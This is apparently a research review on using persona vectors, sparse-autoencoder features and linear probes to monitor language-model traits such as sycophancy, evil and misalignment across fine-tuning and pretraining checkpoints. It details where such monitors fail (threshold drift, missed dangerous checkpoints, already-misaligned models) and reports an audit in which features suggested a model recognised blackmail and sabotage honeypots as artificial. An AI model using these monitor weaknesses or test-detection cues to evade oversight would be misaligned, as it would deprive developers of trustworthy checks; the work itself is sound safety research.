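A dictionary's encoder is nonlinear because it keeps only the strongest features. Der and colleagues found that a per-token dictionary reconstructed turn averages with more than twice the relative error it had on single tokens. An auditor who uses a turn-averaged dictionary searches the same quantity they will later measure with the contrastive direction.

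### Rebuilding the feature from examples

OpenAI's researchers kept using the feature they had found. Under the proposal, an auditor would instead write a description of the feature and build a new direction from that description.

The first step is to read the texts that activate the feature most strongly, preferably from more than one source. From pre-training text alone, #10 might have seemed to concern wartime cruelty, but the chat logs and steered answers suggested a character the model could play. Automatic naming is less thorough, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that checking one feature at a time can't reveal absorption.

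Even an accurate name may not identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features can share one explanation. Der and colleagues' per-token dictionary has a feature named "Jailbroken AI personas providing harmful, dangerous instructional content" and another named "Jailbroken AI personas eagerly providing harmful, dangerous content". Directions built from these two names would probably be very similar, although the features differ.

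The auditor next writes a trait description, which must also define the trait's opposite. The opposite of a toxic character could be a kind character or a neutral assistant, and the choice changes the mean that the auditor subtracts.

From there the standard persona-vector procedure is largely automatic. As *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes it, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. Twenty questions are for extracting the direction and twenty for evaluating it. The target model answers each combination of prompt and question ten times, giving 1,000 extraction responses for each side of the prompt pairs.

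A judge model then filters the responses. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the negative one scores below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence, so that garbled text doesn't enter the average. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead uses 200 pairs of written sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

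The auditor then computes the contrastive direction from the remaining responses. The direction seems to depend little on which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) varied the prompt writer and reports that prompts from even small open models produced vectors that steered Llama-3-8B well. But all of those models wrote prompts for the same traits. If a trait description doesn't capture the feature the dictionary found, a better prompt writer will only follow the wrong description more closely. The judge can't catch the mistake either, because its rubric comes from the same description.

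The final checks must therefore compare the new direction with the original feature. The auditor can compute the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A more demanding check uses the transcripts from the original search. If the feature was strong in 30 of 1,000 transcripts, the new direction should also give high readings on most of those 30. If it doesn't, the description of the feature probably left something out.

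The auditor also needs to compare readings with behaviour on the held-out questions, and can test the new direction by steering with it. But a failed steering test is hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same active feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's output probabilities changed. They found that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without providing a stable direction for steering, because its effect depends on the context.

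### How the name changes the measurement

Der and colleagues ran part of this procedure in reverse, and their results show how many different behaviors a trait's name can cover. They generated responses under opposing prompts for sycophancy, then looked for features that were much stronger in the sycophantic responses. Among the turn-averaged features, one for friendly farewells ranked first, followed by workplace praise and motivational pep talks. A feature for compliments and flattery ranked sixth, and one for agreement with the user's statements ranked ninth. A contrastive direction built from the same responses would include a good deal of general cheerfulness.

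Their results for hallucination, the invention of facts, include a more misleading example. The top turn-averaged feature was 45 times stronger on responses with invented facts than on cautious ones, but it was labeled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events". An auditor who trusted this label might have built a direction for caution, and its readings would have fallen as the model invented more.

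A small example with invented numbers shows how such a distortion enters a reading. Suppose activations have only three dimensions. The first corresponds to a cheerful tone, the second to agreement with false claims, and the third to something absent from the examples. The dictionary has found a feature for agreement with false claims, with direction $f = (0, 1, 0)$. The auditor calls it "sycophancy" and generates contrasting examples. The positive mean is $(4, 3, 0)$ and the negative mean is $(1, -1, 0)$, so the difference is $(3, 4, 0)$. Its length is 5, which gives the direction

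$$d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0).$$

The cosine similarity between $d$ and $f$ is 0.8, which looks reassuring. The auditor then takes readings at three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Mean activation | Contrastive reading | Feature reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 2) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| B | (2, 1.5, 2) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| C | (1, 1, 5) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

From A to B the contrastive reading rises by 1.0, with 0.6 coming from the more cheerful tone and 0.4 from agreement with false claims. If the model had only become more cheerful, with a mean of $(2, 1, 2)$, the contrastive reading would still have risen to 2.0 while the feature reading stayed at 1.0, and the auditor would have wrongly reported growing sycophancy.

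In general, if two unit vectors have cosine similarity $c$, then

$$d = c\,f + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;g,$$

where $g$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $f$. With $c = 0.8$, the weight on $g$ is 0.6, so a large change along $g$ can easily outweigh a small change along $f$. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.017 in size. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance, but the weight on $g$ would be about 0.95.

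The auditor could have avoided this problem by making the negative examples just as cheerful. If their mean had been $(4, -1, 0)$, the difference would have been $(0, 4, 0)$ and the contrastive direction would have matched the feature exactly. This is why it helps to match examples, as *Persona Non Grata* does, although auditors can match only the properties they think of.

Checkpoint C shows a different failure. Its activations have moved by 3 along the third dimension, further than B's moved in any direction, but both readings are the same as at A because neither direction includes that dimension. Defining "sycophancy" more carefully would not add it.

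### Keeping, replacing or mixing directions

An auditor who keeps the feature's own direction doesn't have to trust a description of the feature, and can measure it in two ways. One is to average the feature's strength after encoding, as Wang and colleagues did, which counts only the tokens where it was active. The other is to project the mean activation onto the feature's decoder column, as in the example above. This also counts tokens where the feature was inactive, but the decoder column is trained to reconstruct the activation and may not be the direction that best detects the trait.

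A new contrastive direction avoids the gaps in any one feature. It can also capture a trait that the dictionary has split among several features, as it did with the many forms of "evil" in Der and colleagues' results.

Neither dictionary features nor contrastive directions are always better for steering. *Activation Steering with SAEs*, an early study of GPT-2 XL by Conmy and Nanda, found a single anger feature that improved on the existing contrastive direction for anger. For weddings, a direction rebuilt from dictionary features steered slightly worse than the original contrastive direction.

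A third option combines the two. One version starts from contrasting examples, encodes them with the dictionary, and trains a linear probe on the sparse codes. The probe gives each feature a weight according to how well it predicts the trait. Passing the weights $w$ through the decoder turns them into a single direction in the model's activation space,

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}\,w,$$

which is a weighted sum of the feature directions. The auditor can then see which features contribute and inspect their names.

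Another version cleans an ordinary contrastive direction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode the positive and negative examples, keep the $k$ features whose mean strengths differ most between the two sides, and set the others to zero. They rebuild the activations, add back the original reconstruction error, and take the difference in means as usual. Written out, the cleaned direction before scaling is

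$$v = (\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}) - \sum_{i \notin S} (\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})\,w_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of features kept and $w_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$. The method thus removes the smallest differences and leaves the largest. That helps with random noise, but a large unwanted difference, such as the cheerful tone in the example, would pass straight through.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two variants. One divides each feature's difference by the sum of its variances on the two sides, which favours features that differ consistently. The other builds the direction only from the features with the largest positive and negative differences.

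Zhao and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary has 131,072 features. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of answers showing the desired behaviour when they steered with a difference in means.

| Concept | Ordinary | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
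| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Short-term reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

The paper concludes that cleaning generally helps, but it compares the ordinary direction with the best of the four settings for each concept. Each concept has 50 test prompts, so two percentage points equal one answer, and the averages show no clear pattern as $k$ changes. When the researchers applied the same cleaning to linear probes, it lowered average success at all four settings. Sycophancy is the most encouraging case, since every setting improved the difference-in-means direction, by two to five answers out of 50.

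Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, address the larger unwanted differences. They pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and fit a small dictionary to the differences. Each entry is a possible component of the contrastive direction. To name an entry, they steer the model with it and ask a language model how the answers changed, so the name describes the entry's effect on the output rather than a pattern in the input.

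In one test, a direction for unsafe responses turned out to contain components related to refusal, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. An auditor could use the same method to find and remove the cheerful tone in a sycophancy direction, but someone would have to recognise the tone as unwanted. The evidence again comes from steering.

These studies don't test whether any hybrid would make a better monitor. An auditor who already has the dictionary can still take both the feature reading and the contrastive reading at each checkpoint. If they rise together, the description has probably preserved the trait. If they diverge, as they would in the friendlier model above, the auditor knows which transcripts to read before raising an alarm.

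### Five traits that changed one behaviour

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) applied the probe-and-decoder method to five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, boldness in novel or uncertain situations) and deference. Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of contrasting prompts, fitted nine dictionaries at different layers, and built one direction per trait. The model then worked through 50 tasks under 36 conditions, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question.

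Steering for autonomy reduced the share of the model's tool calls that were questions to the user from 78% without steering to 5%. The model ran code and searched the web instead, and the number of calls other than questions rose by 1.01 standard deviations.

The other four directions, however, had much the same effect. At equal multipliers, all five made the model ask less and act more on its own. The persistence direction changed the autonomy score by 1.29 standard deviations and moved the persistence score by 0.52 the wrong way. Adding the deference direction made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that the five traits share a single "agency axis", the tendency to act independently rather than consult the user. The directions still differed in which actions they produced. The tool-use direction led mostly to web searches, while the autonomy direction led about equally to searches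 and code.

The scores make the overlap look somewhat larger than it was, because Yap counted a task as autonomous if the model asked no questions and as deferential if it asked any. One score therefore had to fall whenever the other rose. Any sufficiently strong steering might also have disrupted the unsteered model's habit of asking questions, which could explain the overlap without a shared trait. At the highest multiplier in the main tests, the tool-use direction was nearly thirteen times the typical size of the activations it was added to. Random directions of the same length would have helped to separate the two explanations, but none of the 35 steered conditions used them.

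On either explanation, separate names and separate directions did not guarantee separate effects. Only measuring every behaviour under every direction revealed the overlap. No pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.09, although most of the vectors came from different layers, where the comparison means little. *The Assistant Axis* uses principal component analysis to find the main dimensions along which its 240 trait directions vary. That can reveal directions that resemble one another, but it would have missed five nearly perpendicular directions with the same effect.

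Two of Yap's traits, risk calibration and tool use, can be compared more closely because their directions came from the same layer and dictionary. Their probes predicted the labels almost equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance on held-out examples. Steering with the tool-use direction increased tool use, but steering with the risk direction made the model ask less without making it do more of anything else.

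The risk direction could still work as a monitor, since a monitor only needs to predict behaviour. But if the direction correlates with cautious behaviour and doesn't contribute to it, further training could change the behaviour without changing the monitor's reading.

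## Experiments that track traits across checkpoints

Two research teams have compared readings on contrastive directions with model behaviour as training changed it. Anthropic's researchers studied models before and after fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues followed 84 fine-tuning runs checkpoint by checkpoint and tested whether the readings could trigger an alarm.

### Readings before and after fine-tuning

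Anthropic tested persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its researchers made fine-tuning datasets that give a model one or more of these traits. Even training on wrong answers to maths problems produced a model that showed all three. How far a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much its answers expressed the trait. The correlation held for both intended changes and side effects.

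These correlations compare finished models trained on different datasets. They don't show when a reading starts to rise during training, or how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

A second experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers used the vectors to choose training data and then watched what happened. They scored training examples by their projection difference,

$$\Delta P_t = (\bar{h}_{\text{data}} - \bar{h}_{\text{own}}) \cdot d_t,$$

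where $\bar{h}_{\text{data}}$ is the mean activation on the responses in the dataset and $\bar{h}_{\text{own}}$ is the mean on the responses the model itself gives before training. They applied this score to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models on examples with high, low or random scores. Models trained on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and low-scoring examples usually had the reverse effect.

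The pattern held even after a language model removed every example that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples didn't look like problems to a human reader either. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. An auditor who has already named a trait can therefore use a vector extracted before training to predict how a dataset will shift that trait in the model.

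### An alarm built from seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues asked whether developers can use readings to identify dangerous checkpoints. They applied their seven fixed trait directions and 115 neutral prompts to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The main experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them.

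The experiments used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, a mixture containing some harmful requests that the model obeys, bad medical advice, and ordinary maths problems. Three others were held out for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Three random seeds per combination and 13 checkpoints per run gave 624 calibration checkpoints and 468 held-out ones.

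The researchers measured behaviour by asking each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o score the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers can be scored, the label changes from safe to dangerous at the fifth misaligned answer, so labels near the threshold are noisy.

For each model, they then fitted a function that predicts the measured rate of misalignment from the seven changes in trait readings. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. They tried several fitting methods, including ridge regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture thresholds and interactions. The table gives results on the held-out checkpoints, 217 dangerous and 251 safe.

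| Input to the alarm | Fitting method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait readings | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Evil persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Dictionary of 256 features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
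| Dictionary of 256 features | Random forest | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| Size of the change in activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The best alarm missed four dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five safe ones. Training loss, which developers already log, was nearly useless. The seven traits clearly outperformed the single evil vector only when a nonlinear method combined their readings. With gradient boosting, which also uses decision trees, their AUC was 0.983, against 0.906 for the evil vector. With ridge regression, the two had almost the same AUC, and the evil vector missed fewer dangerous checkpoints.

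The random forest did worse when the researchers replaced the traits with other directions. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven unrelated concepts, such as verbosity, humour and warmth, and 43.9% with random directions. This is encouraging for an auditor who plans to discover traits first, because it means that the choice of what to measure matters a great deal.

Which traits are tracked may matter more than how many. Tracking honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, and tracking honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together led to the same decisions as tracking the full set. But tracking harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from the Llama model. The ranking of traits by importance also varied between models, and the typical correlation between rankings was close to zero.

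### What the seven readings measure

The seven trait readings changed together across the calibration runs, with a single combination explaining 78.6% of their variation. This combination was mostly a fall in harmlessness and helpfulness alongside a rise in power-seeking. Overlap between the trait directions could have produced this pattern artificially, but the pattern remained dominant after the researchers corrected for the overlap. It also appeared when they analysed the raw activations without any trait directions.

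An alarm that used only that combination missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the combination is not enough by itself. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along the combination, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs had different profiles across the seven traits.

A matched experiment separated the effects of harmful content from the ordinary effects of training. The researchers took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, and trained models on one set or the other. Training on the safety-conscious stories also moved the readings, in the Llama model by up to 72% as much as training on the reckless ones. The alarm still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. All six missed checkpoints had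 misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold.

The experiments validate an alarm for emergent misalignment. They don't show that the sycophancy direction measures sycophancy or that the honesty direction measures honesty, because the researchers fitted all seven readings to one overall outcome. In a second behavioural test, with 20 prompts for each trait, the alarm's predictions agreed well with the total score, but that agreement doesn't show whether each direction measures its own trait. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate probes. An auditor who built a direction for a particular habit would still have to compare its readings with that habit.

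### Why the dictionary result settles little

It is easy to read too much into the dictionary's poor score, because the dictionary had only 256 features. That is fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions of the activations it was supposed to decompose, so it could not give each of thousands of concepts its own feature. Nghiem and colleagues also fitted it to a small sample of activations, in a few seconds per model. OpenAI found the toxic persona with a dictionary of 2.1 million features.

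They also used the dictionary differently from how an auditor would. They fed all 256 feature strengths into the fitted function without looking for the features that responded to misalignment, naming them or discarding the rest. The function had only 156 calibration checkpoints per model to learn from. They also encoded the average activation over all the prompts, although a dictionary trained on single tokens can reconstruct averages badly.

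Even this small dictionary ranked checkpoints fairly well. Its AUC was 0.963 with a random forest, higher than any result for the evil vector, and 0.975 with gradient boosting. It missed so many dangerous checkpoints because its predictions were too low to reach the 6% threshold, which is partly a calibration problem. The experiment shows that a tiny, unsorted dictionary makes a worse alarm than well-chosen traits, but not how a large dictionary with a carefully selected feature would compare.

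### Timing

An alarm is most useful if it goes off before the behaviour appears. In 24 of the held-out runs, both the predicted and the measured misalignment rate crossed 6%. The prediction crossed first in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. On average, it crossed 0.4 training steps earlier, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The longest average lead was ten steps, for Llama on risky financial advice.

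This is weaker than the early warning that OpenAI's researchers hoped for when they saw the toxic persona feature rise in models trained on small amounts of bad data. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which is one sign that readings can change slightly before behaviour does. But the alarm mostly detects a problem at the same time as the 72 questions would. Developers can use it as a quick screen to choose which checkpoints to give a full behavioural test.

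### Where the alarm failed

The alarm's error rates are low only under conditions close to those it was calibrated on. When the researchers applied it to full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, though it still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93. The readings had moved gradually over about 60 steps under LoRA, but they levelled off within ten under full fine-tuning, and the predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed labels from the new runs to find that value.

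The alarm transferred inconsistently to other models. When calibrated on the four smaller models, it flagged every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. The same method missed every dangerous checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibrating on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

Long training caused the opposite error, false alarms. Over 626 steps of training on harmless instruction data, the readings drifted so far that an alarm based only on the main combination flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers corrected this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm the step number and the average rate of drift as inputs. The false-alarm rate then fell to zero for three models and to 2.8% for the fourth, with no misses on a dangerous run of the same length.

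Calibration also needs examples of dangerous checkpoints. The researchers removed all the datasets of harmful advice from calibration and used them for testing. The alarm missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, so it can recognise misalignment from a kind of data it has never seen. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, the misses rose to 68%. For Qwen and Gemma, none of the remaining calibration checkpoints had crossed the 6% line. A random forest predicts averages of the values it was trained on, so the alarm could not go off for those two models. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints, and its alarm missed only 1.9%.

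The worst failure came with models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, for which the standard alarm never went off. One likely reason is that the alarm measures change from the starting point, which subtracts out any misalignment already present. Recalibration didn't make the alarm usable at the normal threshold. The recalibrated alarm was tolerable only when the researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous above a misalignment rate of about 22%. With that cutoff, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

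When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the prompts used to extract the directions, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the old ones and the AUC hardly changed, but the misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In most of these tests, the ranking of checkpoints was more robust than the threshold. A developer could therefore rely on the readings more for choosing which checkpoints to examine first than for declaring any one of them safe. All the runs used supervised fine-tuning, and none involved reinforcement learning or a model that was deliberately hiding its behaviour.

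### Directions that last through pretraining

The fine-tuning runs above were short. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is a harder test of a fixed direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tracks four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) across 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model.

Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers couldn't just tell them to be evil. Instead, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. After the usual filtering by a judge model, they extracted a vector at each checkpoint and tested it by steering.

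Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text. The evil trait reached nearly its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, although later vectors generally had larger effects.

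The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and their content changed too. In the answers used to build the evil vector, sadism became more common early in pretraining, and in the sycophantic answers, indirectness (failing to address a problematic view) became less common. "Evil" readings taken with vectors from different checkpoints would thus measure somewhat different mixtures of traits.

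The results broadly held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that its evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Impolite and sycophantic vectors from the same period mostly still worked. How long a direction lasts seems to depend on the trait and the model.

### Why steering is not enough

It may seem odd that a vector with a similarity of 0.3 to the final direction can still steer the final model. The arithmetic explains how this is possible, and why such a vector might be bad at measurement. Write the early direction as

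$$d_{\text{early}} = 0.3\,d_{\text{late}} + 0.95\,g,$$

where $g$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d_{\text{late}}$. Adding ten units of the early direction to an activation pushes it three units along the late one. If movement along $g$ has little effect on the answers, the model will show the trait, and a researcher can turn up the strength if three units are too few.

A reading has no such control. Suppose that during training the mean activation moves by 1 along $d_{\text{late}}$ and by −0.5 along $g$. The late direction registers a rise of 1. The early direction registers

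$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.95 \times (-0.5) \approx -0.18,$$

a slight fall. If the late direction is the better measure of the trait, the old reading has the wrong sign. Pretraining is an extreme case, since neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions and a short fine-tuning run changes a model far less. But the example shows why an auditor can't infer from successful steering that a reading is still accurate.

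Steering can also succeed while its effect depends on the persona the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a preference direction learned from a model acting as its usual assistant. When the model chose between two tasks under six personas, steering with this direction moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversation, however, steering with the same direction could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

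### When the persona or the features change

The character a model is playing also affects how it represents a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracts trait vectors again after prompting the model to adopt various personas. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona. Larger differences in direction were associated with differences in steering effects and probe performance. The paper warns that monitors built on the default assistant may get worse as a model moves away from that role.

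This complicates checkpoint monitoring, because auditors are often trying to detect a move away from the default role. In OpenAI's experiments, emergent misalignment looks much like a shift towards a toxic persona. But the ICML work changed personas with prompts, without changing the weights, so we can only infer that its findings apply to training. The alarm built by Nghiem and colleagues kept working while models became misaligned, which suggests that directions from the default assistant can keep working through at least the early part of such a shift.

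Dictionary features have a related problem. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries to six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The dictionaries still reconstructed the activations fairly well, with about 7% to 8% more variance left unexplained, but the features fired on different inputs. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, the features active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either.

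They studied refusal as an example. In the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they found the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. A direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base model's list left the share at about 70%. The base model had no chat format, so the researchers had to present the requests differently, which may account for part of the gap.

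Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses. A feature's name can therefore become inaccurate even though its direction in the dictionary stays fixed. If a feature called "violent crime" starts to fire on every request the model should refuse, its average strength will rise even if the text is no more violent. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports another source of instability. Activations stayed closely aligned during fine-tuning, but the dictionary codes computed from them diverged. This is plausible if the encoder has a cut-off, because a small change in the activations can then switch a feature on or off. A contrastive reading has no cut-off, so it changes smoothly with the activations.

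Refitting the dictionary during training again makes it hard to match features between versions. The directions may also move. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which updates a dictionary from one pretraining checkpoint to the next, finds that feature directions keep shifting after their meaning has formed and settle only late in training.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to activations pooled from every checkpoint. They used it to follow a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on maths. About ten features accounted for most of the change, and the ones that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding those features' directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct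 and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level of the trained model. The method gives each feature the same direction at every checkpoint, although its meaning could still change. Because the method needs all the checkpoints before it starts, it is better suited to reviewing a training run afterwards than to detecting problems during it.

### Reusing a direction or extracting it again

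An auditor who distrusts an old direction can extract a new one from the current checkpoint. The best evidence on whether this is necessary comes from experiments in which researchers trained probes on one version of a model and applied them unchanged to later versions.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two models for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and a variant that trains on top of low-precision weights did so in 54%. Across all the updates, the private-information probes had a drop that large in 57% of cases and the refusal probes in 8%. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually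 still there in a slightly different direction.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a more reassuring result. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the original test and 0.053 on a new one. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the requests barely differ, so it had little effect on how well the probes separated the two groups.

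Other results support Duan's view. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after fine-tuning on refusals. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

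All of these studies test whether a probe can still distinguish texts within a given model, but trait readings are compared across checkpoints. If training raised every text's projection by 1 for some irrelevant reason, the texts would keep their order and the AUC would stay the same, but the trait reading would rise by 1. A direction can therefore pass all of these tests and still give a misleading trend. The comparisons with measured behaviour in the experiments by Anthropic and by Nghiem and colleagues are more relevant, although they cover fewer kinds of training.

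Extracting a new direction at every checkpoint creates a different difficulty. If the mean activation goes from $\bar{h}$ to $\bar{h}'$ and the direction from $d$ to $d'$, the reading changes by

$$\bar{h}' \cdot d' - \bar{h} \cdot d = (\bar{h}' - \bar{h}) \cdot d + \bar{h}' \cdot (d' - d).$$

The first term on the right is the change measured along the old direction. The second comes from changing the direction. Suppose the model's mean activation on the test prompts stays at $(1, 2)$ while the direction changes from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The reading falls from 2.2 to 2.0 solely because the direction changed.

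Re-extraction also relies on the changed model to act out both the trait and its opposite, which it sometimes can't do. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction from one model, but that using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version recovered it. Reuse can therefore supply a direction when re-extraction fails, though the paper leaves open whether its broader map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

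Duan's remedy was to keep the old probe and realign the new model's activations with the old model's, without using labels. This repaired all 111 degraded cases that needed it. But it could be dangerous for trait monitoring, because if the realignment makes the new model's average activation match the old average, it removes the shift that a trait reading is supposed to detect.

A safer method is to keep the original direction for the whole run and extract a new one at intervals as a check. The auditor should also save each checkpoint's mean activation, a single vector, so that any new direction can be applied to all the earlier checkpoints. This gives two complete series, each with a fixed direction. If both show the same trend, the choice of direction probably didn't cause it. If they disagree, only a behavioural test can show which one to believe.

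## How Anthropic's model audits have combined the two tools

Most of the experiments so far used small open models and traits that researchers had induced on purpose. Anthropic has applied both tools to its own large models during ordinary training and reports the results in its system cards, the documents that describe the tests on each new model. Nobody induced the behaviour on purpose, so the results show what the tools find in practice, but researchers have no known correct answers to use in counting the tools' mistakes.

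### Comparing two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers fitted a dictionary to the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They then ran the dictionary on an early checkpoint and the final model, and ranked the features by how much their mean strength per token had risen from the first to the second.

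They repeated this on several sets of text. Four put the model in contrived situations with a motive or an invitation to misbehave. Two others, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls. The table gives the ranks of the four features Anthropic singled out. A dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
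|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Together, the features suggested that the model had come to treat these scenarios as artificial. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the rise could not have come from the model writing that it was in a test. The pretraining documents showed minimal change, so a general drift in the activations is unlikely to explain the rise. The chat questions showed large changes, but mostly in features for conversation formatting.

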